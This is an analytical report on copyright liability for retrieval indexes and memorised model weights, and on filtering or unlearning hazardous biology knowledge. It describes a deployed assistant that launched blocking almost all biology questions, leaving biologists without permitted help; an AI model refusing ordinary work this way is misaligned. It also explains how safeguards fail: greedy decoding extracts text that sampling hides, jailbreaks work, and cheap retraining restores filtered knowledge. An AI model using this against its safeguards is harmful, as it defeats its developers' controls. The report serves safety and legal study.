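Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, part of the DMCA, shields online services from damages for several kinds of activity. Section 512(c) covers material that a service stores at the direction of a user, such as a video on YouTube. Section 512(d) covers tools that refer users to infringing material elsewhere, including directories, indexes and links. To keep either protection, a service must not profit directly from infringement it could control, and must act promptly once it knows of the infringement, even if nobody has sent a notice.

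A RAG index fits this law badly, despite the word "indexes". The company's own crawler copied the book, so no user directed the storage. The passages don't refer anyone to another site either, since the system pastes their text into a prompt and the model writes an answer from it. Section 512(b), on temporary caching, fits better. In Field v. Google (2006), a court in Nevada applied it to the copies of web pages that Google kept in its cache. But section 512(b) requires the service to pass the pages on unmodified, and the company cuts its documents into pieces and rewords them.

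Parts of the assistant could still qualify for a safe harbor. Section 512(c) may cover documents that customers upload to the index, and section 512(d) may cover links that the assistant shows next to its answers. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly protects hosts only for information that their users provided.

A company that removes the book on the day the notice arrives may therefore still be liable for having copied it. Prompt removal is still worthwhile, because ignoring a notice makes wilfulness easier to prove. US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, but normally no more than $30,000 otherwise.

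A valid notice also has to help the service locate the material. For a website, a URL is enough. The publisher can't see inside the company's index, so it may only be able to provide a question and an answer that quoted the book. The company can trace that answer much more easily if it logs which passages went into each prompt.

### Suits over retrieval in the United States

Dow Jones and the New York Post sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, in October 2024. They object both to the copying of their articles into its retrieval index and to answers that reproduce or summarise them. The claim about the index is broader, because it would make an operator liable as soon as it stores an article, even if it filters its answers so that none ever quotes the article. The New York Times also sued Perplexity in December 2025.

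Close summaries also carry legal risk. In Advance Local Media v. Cohere, publishers objected to summaries that followed their articles without quoting them, and in November 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss that claim. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) cites two other 2025 rulings that let plaintiffs pursue claims over outputs resembling their works. In an earlier case, a court dismissed the claim that every output of a model infringes the books used to train it. These rulings decided only which claims could proceed, and none established infringement.

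An operator's main defence would be fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses. In 2025 the judges in Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta accepted it for training language models on books, though the Kadrey judge stressed that the authors had offered little evidence of harm to their market. The defence failed in Thomson Reuters v. Ross, a case about an AI tool for legal research, mainly because Ross was building a substitute for the original product. That reasoning is a bad sign for retrieval, because an assistant that answers from a stored article competes with the article more directly than a model trained on it does.

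Lemley and Cooper count over a hundred pending lawsuits about generative AI and copyright, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new ones in that month.

### Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice also mostly concerns retrieval. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over Gemini's use of its articles. It cited as an example a 2023 article about a singer, Kozsó, who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), when a user asked Gemini for a summary, it described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water. The article did not mention a pool, and one with those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

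Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun deliberating. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, the court often follows such opinions and has not set a date for judgment.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), Szpunar would leave chatbots free to report the facts in an article. Retrieval can infringe in either of two situations:

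- The chatbot gained access unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall.
- The answer recognisably reuses the article's expression, to the point where the user no longer needs to read the original.

If answers systematically do the latter, the provider also makes the article available to the public, which is a separate infringement. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures to prevent that use. Szpunar doesn't specify any measures, but Cornelißen suggests some that would fit, such as instructions not to quote, limits on the length of borrowed passages and an automatic comparison with the original.

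Google had argued that publishers who put articles online without a paywall implicitly agree to this use. According to Rijo, Szpunar rejects that argument and adds that paraphrasing does not by itself make an answer lawful, though the dolphin summary probably is. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports that he took the same view of consent in a Belgian case two weeks later. In his view, an online service that reuses an article the publisher has already put on the web carries out a new act, which falls within the publisher's exclusive right.

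The opinion helps the company's publisher only by analogy. Like Company's claim relies on a special right for press publishers, which doesn't protect books, lasts two years, and excludes anything published before June 2019. It therefore covers neither the book nor the old bakery article, though both still have ordinary copyright. The opinion also concerns pages that a chatbot fetches when someone asks a question. An index that stores a whole book for months is harder to excuse as a short-lived technical copy.

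Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing shows that Gemini trained on these articles, but answers them for completeness. The EU's exception for text and data mining generally permits training if the developer had lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out in machine-readable form. A robots.txt file, which gives instructions to crawlers, can serve as the opt-out. The exception lets a developer keep copies only as long as they are needed for mining, so it would not let the developer move a book from its training data into its retrieval index.

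Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, considers the training questions inadmissible and discusses the trained model itself in a hypothetical part of the analysis, where some views are expressly provisional. If the court agrees, its judgment will leave open whether model weights can be a copy.

### Song lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Its evidence was a set of chat transcripts. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* describes how GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics by song title, then for the chorus or the next verse, and received nearly the original words.

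On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court Munich I ruled for GEMA. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* summarises the reasoning:

1. Users can retrieve the lyrics from the model, so its parameters must contain them.
2. EU law defines reproduction broadly. It doesn't matter that the parameters hold probability values instead of a plain copy of the text.
3. The memorised lyrics are therefore reproductions.
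4. The exception for text and data mining covers copies made for analysis. Lyrics that stay in the finished model serve no analysis, so the exception doesn't apply.

The first step is sound for long, word-for-word text when retrieval is off, because a model might guess a baker's name but not three verses of a song. The last step is the most open to challenge. Szpunar's reading of the exception is more favorable to developers, although a court could allow the copying that training requires and still object to what remains in the model.

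The Munich order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI must also disclose how it used them and the profits it made, and it owes damages that the court will set later. As Hogan Lovells summarises it, the order doesn't prescribe how OpenAI must comply. OpenAI could retrain the model, try to make it unlearn the lyrics, or move it to servers abroad, but moving it would not make the infringing answers lawful. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

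A week earlier, the English High Court had decided in Getty Images v Stability AI that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its claims about training and the generated images during the trial, leaving a claim that Stability had imported an infringing copy, the model, into the United Kingdom. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy even if it stored no pictures, because making it had involved copying them. The court disagreed. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a commentary on both cases, quotes its finding that Stable Diffusion did not "store or reproduce" Getty's images.

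The judgments conflict less than their results suggest, because the courts ruled on different facts. The Munich court had GEMA's transcripts of a model supplying lyrics on request, and concluded that the model contained the lyrics. The High Court had to decide whether a model that did not contain the works could still count as a copy of them. An English judge with GEMA's transcripts might well have decided differently.

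Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Even a win for Getty would leave some questions open, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. For example, it would not resolve the claims Getty dropped at trial.

### GEMA v Suno

The same Munich chamber later decided a second case, against Suno, whose product turns written prompts into songs. According to Conventus Law, the court prohibited four acts in relation to six compositions:

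- copying them for training in the United States
- reproducing them in Germany through memorisation in the model
- communicating them to the public by offering the model
- reproducing and communicating them through the model's outputs

The court applied US copyright law to the training and rejected fair use. That ruling will have little influence on American judges, two of whom had already accepted the defence for training on books. The prohibition on offering the model matters more for anyone who distributes weights, because making a model that has memorised a song available can infringe copyright even before anyone prompts it for the song.

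Removal can address only some of these acts. An output filter addresses the last, and successful unlearning addresses the last three, because a model that no longer contains the compositions cannot reproduce or communicate them. Neither can undo the copying done during training, and a developer that trains again on the same recordings repeats it.

### How easily a work has to come out

American courts have rejected the idea that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data, but Lemley and Cooper point out that the courts have not yet decided whether a model that memorised a work is a copy of it. The Copyright Act defines copies as material objects from which people can perceive or reproduce a work, directly or with the aid of a machine. A weight file could meet that definition, but so far the law has dealt with objects that reproduce the same work every time,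 whereas a language model might produce the text on one attempt and something else on the next.

Lemley and Cooper predict a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They find this test unsatisfying as policy but consider it the most likely outcome under current law. (Lemley used to represent AI companies in several of these cases.) Cooper and Grimmelmann are stricter. They hold that a model is a copy of any work it has memorised, and that the design of the surrounding system affects only whether the text comes out. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* is more lenient than either, since it would recognise a copy only where someone can perceive the work through normal use of the medium.

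Extraction is a matter of degree. If p₁ to p₅₀ are the probabilities that a model gives to each correct next token of a 50-token passage, the chance of producing the passage exactly is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If every p is 0.99, P is about 0.61, and the passage appears on most attempts. If unlearning lowers every p to 0.8, P falls to about 0.000014, or one attempt in 70,000, and a tester who samples answers at random will probably conclude that the passage is gone. But the correct token is still the most probable one at every step, so anyone who sets the program to always pick the top token will get the whole passage on the first try. Users of a downloaded model can do this easily, and many paid services allow it too. An operator that wants to meet the functional test therefore has to check both random sampling and top-token generation.

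In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested a range of open-weight models on 200 books from a common training dataset. The amount memorised varied greatly with the model family, the model's size and the book. In extreme cases, a model had memorised an entire book, and the researchers could get it to generate the text almost word for word. A developer therefore cannot answer a publisher's claim about one book by citing a low average across the whole training set.

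### Whether unlearning or a filter would cure the infringement

The value of each remedy depends on which of these views a court adopts. None of the sources analyzes the remedies this way, so the table applies the sources' reasoning to each remedy.

| View | Output filter | Approximate unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Munich court | Stops infringing answers, but the copy stays in the weights | Works if users can no longer retrieve the text |
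| High Court in Getty | Unnecessary for weights that store no copy, though answers could still infringe | Unnecessary for weights that store no copy |
| Lemley and Cooper | May be enough for a closed service, but not for public weights | Works if extraction becomes difficult |
| *Lost in (incidental) memorization* | Probably enough for a closed service | Works if normal use no longer produces the text |
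| Cooper and Grimmelmann | Leaves the copy in place | Works only if nobody can reconstruct the text from the weights |
| Szpunar, on retrieved articles | Helps if access was lawful and the filter also catches close paraphrases | No effect, because the text comes from the web |

Evidence on whether removed text can be recovered matters most under Cooper and Grimmelmann's view. Chapters that return after light retraining on unrelated text were still in the weights, but if someone recovers them by training the model on the book itself or by using a long optimised prompt, that person may have supplied the copy.

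Removing a book for copyright reasons is a narrower task than the biosecurity reviewer's or the baker's, because the model only has to lose the book's wording. The methods tested on MUSE also suppressed answers to questions about the novels. A forget term that penalises reproducing long exact passages, with questions about the plot in the retain set, would match the legal claim better and should damage the model's other abilities less.

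Whether weights are a copy also affects what a court can order. Section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets a court order infringing copies to be destroyed, or disposed of in another reasonable way, as part of a final judgment. If a weight file qualifies, one memorised novel could in principle lead a court to order the destruction of the whole file, though the court would not have to. A developer that can show it has effectively removed the novel from the weights has a much better argument for a milder order.

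### The publisher's demand, layer by layer

Suppose the company's servers are in Frankfurt. It first confirms that the publisher owns the rights and has named the correct edition, since takedown notices are often wrong. It hides the book's 400 passages the same day, then erases them along with any translations and long extracts in other documents. It keeps only the copies it must retain as evidence. Ordinary reviews can stay. A chapter-by-chapter retelling that follows the book closely is riskier to keep, and someone should read it before the company decides.

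To keep the text out of answers, the company can compare each answer with the book. It might store a hash of every run of eight words and block any answer with five consecutive matches, which is twelve consecutive words from the book. The hashes need a secret key. Without one, anyone who had the list and knew the book's first seven words could find the eighth by trying every word in the dictionary until a hash matched, then repeat the process to recover the rest of the book. An unkeyed list might itself be a copy of the book under Lemley and Cooper's test. The filter will miss paraphrases, so the company should also instruct the model to summarise briefly and link to a lawful source. Its live search should respect paywalls and skip pirate sites.

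To test the weights, the company turns retrieval off and uses the whole book. Its 400 passages of 300 tokens make 120,000 tokens, or 1,200 stretches of 100. The company gives the model the first 50 tokens of each stretch, records the probability of the next 50, and checks whether the model reproduces them when it always picks the most likely token. If a dozen famous lines come out, they may well be quotations found all over the web, and the company has good grounds to tell the publisher that the model has not memorised a substantial part of the book. If whole chapters come out, then on the Munich court's reasoning every copy of the model in Frankfurt is a reproduction of those chapters, and without a licence a filter would be only a temporary measure.

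In that case, the company may do better to try other models before unlearning. Different models memorise different books, so it can run the same 1,200 tests on other open-weight models of similar quality and switch to one that hasn't memorised this title. It would have to repeat its fine-tuning and its tests for the baker's name and the virology papers, but having a model that doesn't reproduce the book in the first place is a stronger position than arguing that an approximate method worked. If no other model is good enough, the company can unlearn the wording and test again with both ways of generating text, at every precision it uses.

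Switching to a new model does not affect fine-tuned versions of the old one that the company has already published. Under the reasoning in GEMA v Suno, offering those weights could be a separate infringement. The publisher could also contact the site that hosts them. Because the company uploaded the files, the site stores them at the direction of a user, which section 512(c) covers. If an American court accepts that weights can be a copy, a standard takedown notice about one book could lead the site to remove an entire model.

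## Commitments to keep hazardous knowledge out

Someone inside the company flagged the virology papers as hazardous, so no statute or court order specifies how to respond. The company has to decide what to promise about the material. AI developers face the same decision on a larger scale and can make four different promises.

| Promise | Evidence that would support it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
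| The model never trained on the material | The filter's rules and error rates, the share of text it removed, and a comparison with a model trained without it | Documents the filter missed, or later training on the subject |
| The model has unlearned it | Failed attempts at recovery, in several answer formats and at every precision in use | Light retraining |
| The assistant will not state it | Persistent attacks by skilled testers, with rates of missed and wrongly blocked requests | A jailbreak, or a copy of the weights without the safeguards |
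| The assistant's tools will not fetch it | An exhaustive search of the index, and tests of every search path | A new crawl, a second search tool, or a user who pastes the text in |

A developer can keep a promise about training data and still have a model that answers dangerous questions from a retrieved paper. A promise about what the model will answer is closer to what the reviewer wants, but it applies only to people who use the company's own service.

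### Filtering the training data

The most detailed public evidence on training data comes from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without dual-use biology. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A language model drew up a blocklist of about 6,000 terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A program then searched more than 400 million training documents for these terms and accepted any document with fewer than two of them.
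2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, scored the rest. The filter dropped every document that scored above a threshold.

About 92% of the pretraining documents passed the first stage, which needs only a text search. The whole procedure therefore took little computing compared with training:

(2.62 × 10²⁰) / (3.14 × 10²²) ≈ 0.8%

A stricter version left out the classifier and dropped every document with two or more blocked terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining set. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and scientific material. The filtered models trained on some documents more than once to reach the same total.

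The table gives closed-book scores in per cent. Both biology columns use the question sets that O'Brien and colleagues cleaned of easy shortcuts, where random guessing would score 25%. The last column is the average score on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | Biology, options shown together | Biology, each answer scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
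| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

When each answer was scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. When the options were shown together, the blocklist removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. The rest of that lead could come from real knowledge or remaining shortcuts. The unfiltered model was also weak, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it passed 50% on the original WMDP biology test.

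The researchers then tried to train the knowledge back into the models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of biology text, over ten times as much as the best methods applied after training withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

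O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred could probably run thousands. They expect the training text to be harder to obtain, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

The open-book test showed that the filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even when the abstract contained the answer, so the two methods cover different weaknesses. No combination of methods withstood further training when a text was also supplied. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it taught them the style of the test.

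Filtering may work better for removing facts than attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist attacks any better. They suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, while a model can be abusive without knowing any such fact.

### Larger models and protein models

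*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* with less than $100 of computing. The paper reports a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Filtering is already the usual safeguard for biological models. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, for example, left large groups of viral data out of training.

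Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, both with viral proteins in the training data and with them filtered out. In one task, a model ranks mutations by their predicted effect, and its score is the ranking's correlation with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter. So on this task, the filter reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, with no measurable loss on other proteins.

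The filter's effect varied widely between viruses. One family accounted for about 78% of the largest model's decline in predicting viral sequences, and on the mutation task, performance on some families barely fell. A reviewer who saw only the average effect could think the filter covered viruses it had barely affected.

The protection was also cheap to remove. Further training on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance, and the computing cost only $47 to $79 even for the largest model. That model needed three to six times as much computation as one about a fifth of its size. Maiwald and colleagues' experiment therefore supports a promise that the model is worse at a task when released, but not that it will stay worse.

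Maiwald and colleagues cite two language-model experiments that also found a larger effect in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested models with up to 1.8 billion weights, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 5 billion. The evidence on recovery is less consistent. In the protein models, recovery took a larger share of the original training tokens as model size increased, which Maiwald and colleagues note is contrary to the earlier finding on language models. All these models are small compared with the leading commercial ones.

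### What developers disclose about filtering

Anthropic published its own filtering experiment in August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on synthetic examples, but running it on a whole training corpus would have been too expensive, so they chose a much smaller fine-tuned classifier that was nearly as accurate. When they added a prompted model as a second check, the trained model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than with no filtering, so accuracy on synthetic examples was a poor guide to a filter's effect on the trained model.

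With the chosen filter, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the lead over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The post describes an experiment, not the training of a released Claude model. The experiment showed no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose, but it did not test whether further training or a supplied text would restore the removed knowledge.

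Anthropic visibly relies on controls over answers for its 2026 models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes data cleaning only in general terms, "including deduplication and classification". The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 is for general use, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is for a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic believes that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without its safeguards, so it does not claim that the weights lack hazardous knowledge.

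When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, classifiers flagged requests on subjects including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. This safeguard limits the skill available to the user more than the information, because the weaker model can still read any virology papers the search tool returns.

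Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked. This inconvenienced biologists, though more than 95% of all sessions were unaffected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. By then, flagged requests went to the newer Opus 5. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic also lists them as blocked for Fable 5.1.

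OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says the company used safety classifiers to remove some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and cautions that filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context. OpenAI reused these filters for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the company also cut several biology datasets by about half.

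OpenAI then tested how capable a well-funded attacker could make gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how staff trained the larger model to browse the web and to use expert data on biological risks. The retrained model did not reach "High", the level at which OpenAI considers a model a serious biological or cyber risk, and it did worse than o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model. However, OpenAI found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models.

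This is better evidence about the released system than a closed-book score, because the attacker could use both further training and search. The published comparison has no unfiltered version of gpt-oss, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no leading developer had published precise details of what it filtered, how much it removed or how it judged success.

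Not every developer filters for particular hazards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data. The developer plans to use filters tailored to individual harms for future models.

### Safety frameworks and the EU code

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can help someone do. Anthropic, for example, treats help with known chemical or biological weapons separately from help with new ones. Developers can use filtering and unlearning to keep a model below a threshold or to reduce the risk if it is above one. The threshold covers retrieval only if testers give the model its search tools, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

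The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns the most capable models. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* names four examples of mitigations in the code:

- filtering and cleaning the training data
- changing the model's behaviour
- giving access in stages
- offering tools that help other deployers reduce the risks

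A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* gives a similar list. Filtering is an explicit option, but only an example. Neither list includes unlearning, though unlearning could count as a change in behaviour.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also lists "downstream tool safeguards", which might sound like a rule for search tools. BCLP's description suggests that the phrase refers to safety tools for other companies. None of these lists specifically covers the contents of a retrieval index. A developer would have to deal with that risk through the code's general duty to assess systemic risks and reduce them to an acceptable level.

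According to BCLP, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market. That report would be a natural place to disclose a filter's rules, its error rates and the open-book results. The company in the running example uses someone else's model, so it would probably not have to write one, but it could ask the developer for the same evidence.

### Hosted models and public weights

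The company that hosts a model can correct a flawed commitment after release. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of launch without having to change the model. A host can also delete a paper from its index the day someone flags it, or suspend web search. Users can't switch these controls off, although they may find ways around them.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model without the output filter, attach any index they like and train the weights further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in July 2026 that open-weight models are very difficult to guard or monitor. He nevertheless opposed banning them and called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

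Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes an industry letter supporting open weights, with 235 signatories including NVIDIA and Amazon. The letter makes a fair point that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If someone stole Fable 5's weights, they would not get the classifiers, which run on Anthropic's servers. A thief who took a filtered model would at least have to train it on the missing material.

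Data filtering therefore matters most for models with public weights, but it is not enough to safeguard them. O'Brien worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. In O'Brien's view, a durable safeguard would also have to stop the model from reasoning about the hazardous subject in context, and known techniques can't yet do that reliably.

The company's assistant falls between these cases. The company controls the index and the filters, but the original weights are public.

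### Whether removal is worth its cost

Unlike a filter on answers, removal can protect against a successful jailbreak, because a model with no knowledge of a subject can reveal nothing about it. Filtering the training data also adds little expense for a developer that is going to train a model anyway. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the loss of ability outside biology can be small.

The harm to biology research is harder to measure. Anthropic gives two examples of how closely useful and dangerous work can overlap. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A model without this knowledge would be less useful to attackers, but also to vaccine laboratories. MMLU tests biology with exam questions, so it can't measure the loss to professional research.

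People also disagree about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The industry letter argues that it does. Amodei considers the opposite at least as likely in biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Neither side offers a measurement. Amodei's proposal to settle the question by testing models before release is sensible, but the tests would have to measure help to defenders as well as attackers, which WMDP scores don't do.

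Trusted access gives vetted people more than the public gets, so that a developer need not restrict everyone equally. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a programme the company is setting up with the US government to let life scientists use Mythos-class models. The first participants are enrolled, but for now most researchers in biology and chemistry can use only Opus-class models. Broad safeguards will therefore continue to restrict honest researchers until they are vetted.

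Vetting can also fail, because a vetted user may share an account or lie about a project. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a cheaper arrangement for hosted models. A developer could train the model on filtered data and keep the dual-use papers in a database that only trusted users can search. The filtered model can still use text supplied to it, which is a weakness when the weights are public but useful here. This would work less well for practical skill that no paper spells out. The developer could also train a second version further on the removed material, but would have to maintain and test both versions.

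Roland and colleagues propose a single model with removable parts. Their method, GRAM, adds a group of neurons for each sensitive subject and, like the gradient masking described earlier, lets text on that subject change only that group. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a test with four subjects, each of which the developer can switch on or off, giving 2⁴ = 16 versions from one training run. Deleting a group worked about as well as filtering and was about as resistant to retraining.

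Anthropic does not use GRAM in any production model, and the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do professional work. Anthropic also concedes that some dual-use skills may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them.

Another objection is that better models will work out what nobody taught them. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* considers this possibility for models that keep learning after release and can derive missing knowledge. In experiments so far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, which suggests the opposite. But those models were small, and the tests gave them little chance to reason at length or look things up. A model that can plan a search and combine information from ten papers needs much less knowledge in its weights.

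On this evidence, a developer that publishes weights has good reason to filter narrowly hazardous material before training, because filtering takes few resources and slows attackers down. For a hosted assistant with search, most of the benefit comes from controlling what it retrieves and answers. Broadly removing virology from the weights would deprive every user of useful knowledge, and the assistant could still read about it through search.

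### Deciding the hazard flag

The company first has someone other than the reviewer read the fifty flagged passages. If thirty contain only first-year virology, the company returns them to the general index and records why, so that the next reviewer doesn't flag them again.

The company should test how much the other twenty passages add to what the assistant can answer. Experts can write 100 harmless proxy questions, like those in WMDP, and ask the assistant each one with and without the passages. If it answers 30 correctly without the passages and 32 with them, hiding them would achieve little. If it answers 75 correctly with them, access to the passages is a large part of the risk. The experts should also test longer tasks, because a model that answers single questions well may still fail to combine the answers.

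If the passages make a large difference, the company moves them to a separate index that only vetted staff can search, using an account that records each query. It leaves no copy in the general index, even behind a filter. Live web search needs its own check on each fetched page. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Opus 5 similarly check everything the model reads, including search results, files and material from connected tools.

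The company should not try to unlearn virology. The available methods would damage the first-year material the company has just brought back, light retraining could restore much of what they removed, and the original model would remain public. If the assistant scores high on the proxy questions even without the passages, a classifier that screens questions and answers is a better remedy. It can decline flagged requests or send them to a person, and the company can correct it when it blocks a student. The company could also look for a base model whose developer filtered the data and published the test results, because one sentence about filtering in a model card is weak evidence.

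The company can then promise that the general assistant's tools will not fetch the twenty passages and that the assistant will decline questions on their subject. It can't promise that the model has no knowledge of that subject. It should publish how many times testers tried to break each promise and how many attempts succeeded. If it fine-tunes the model, it can also state that it left the passages out of the fine-tuning data, and keep the log as proof.

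These promises need an owner and a review date. The company should repeat the search for copies after each large crawl. It should also rerun the proxy questions whenever it changes the base model, because a more capable model may extract much more from the same twenty passages.
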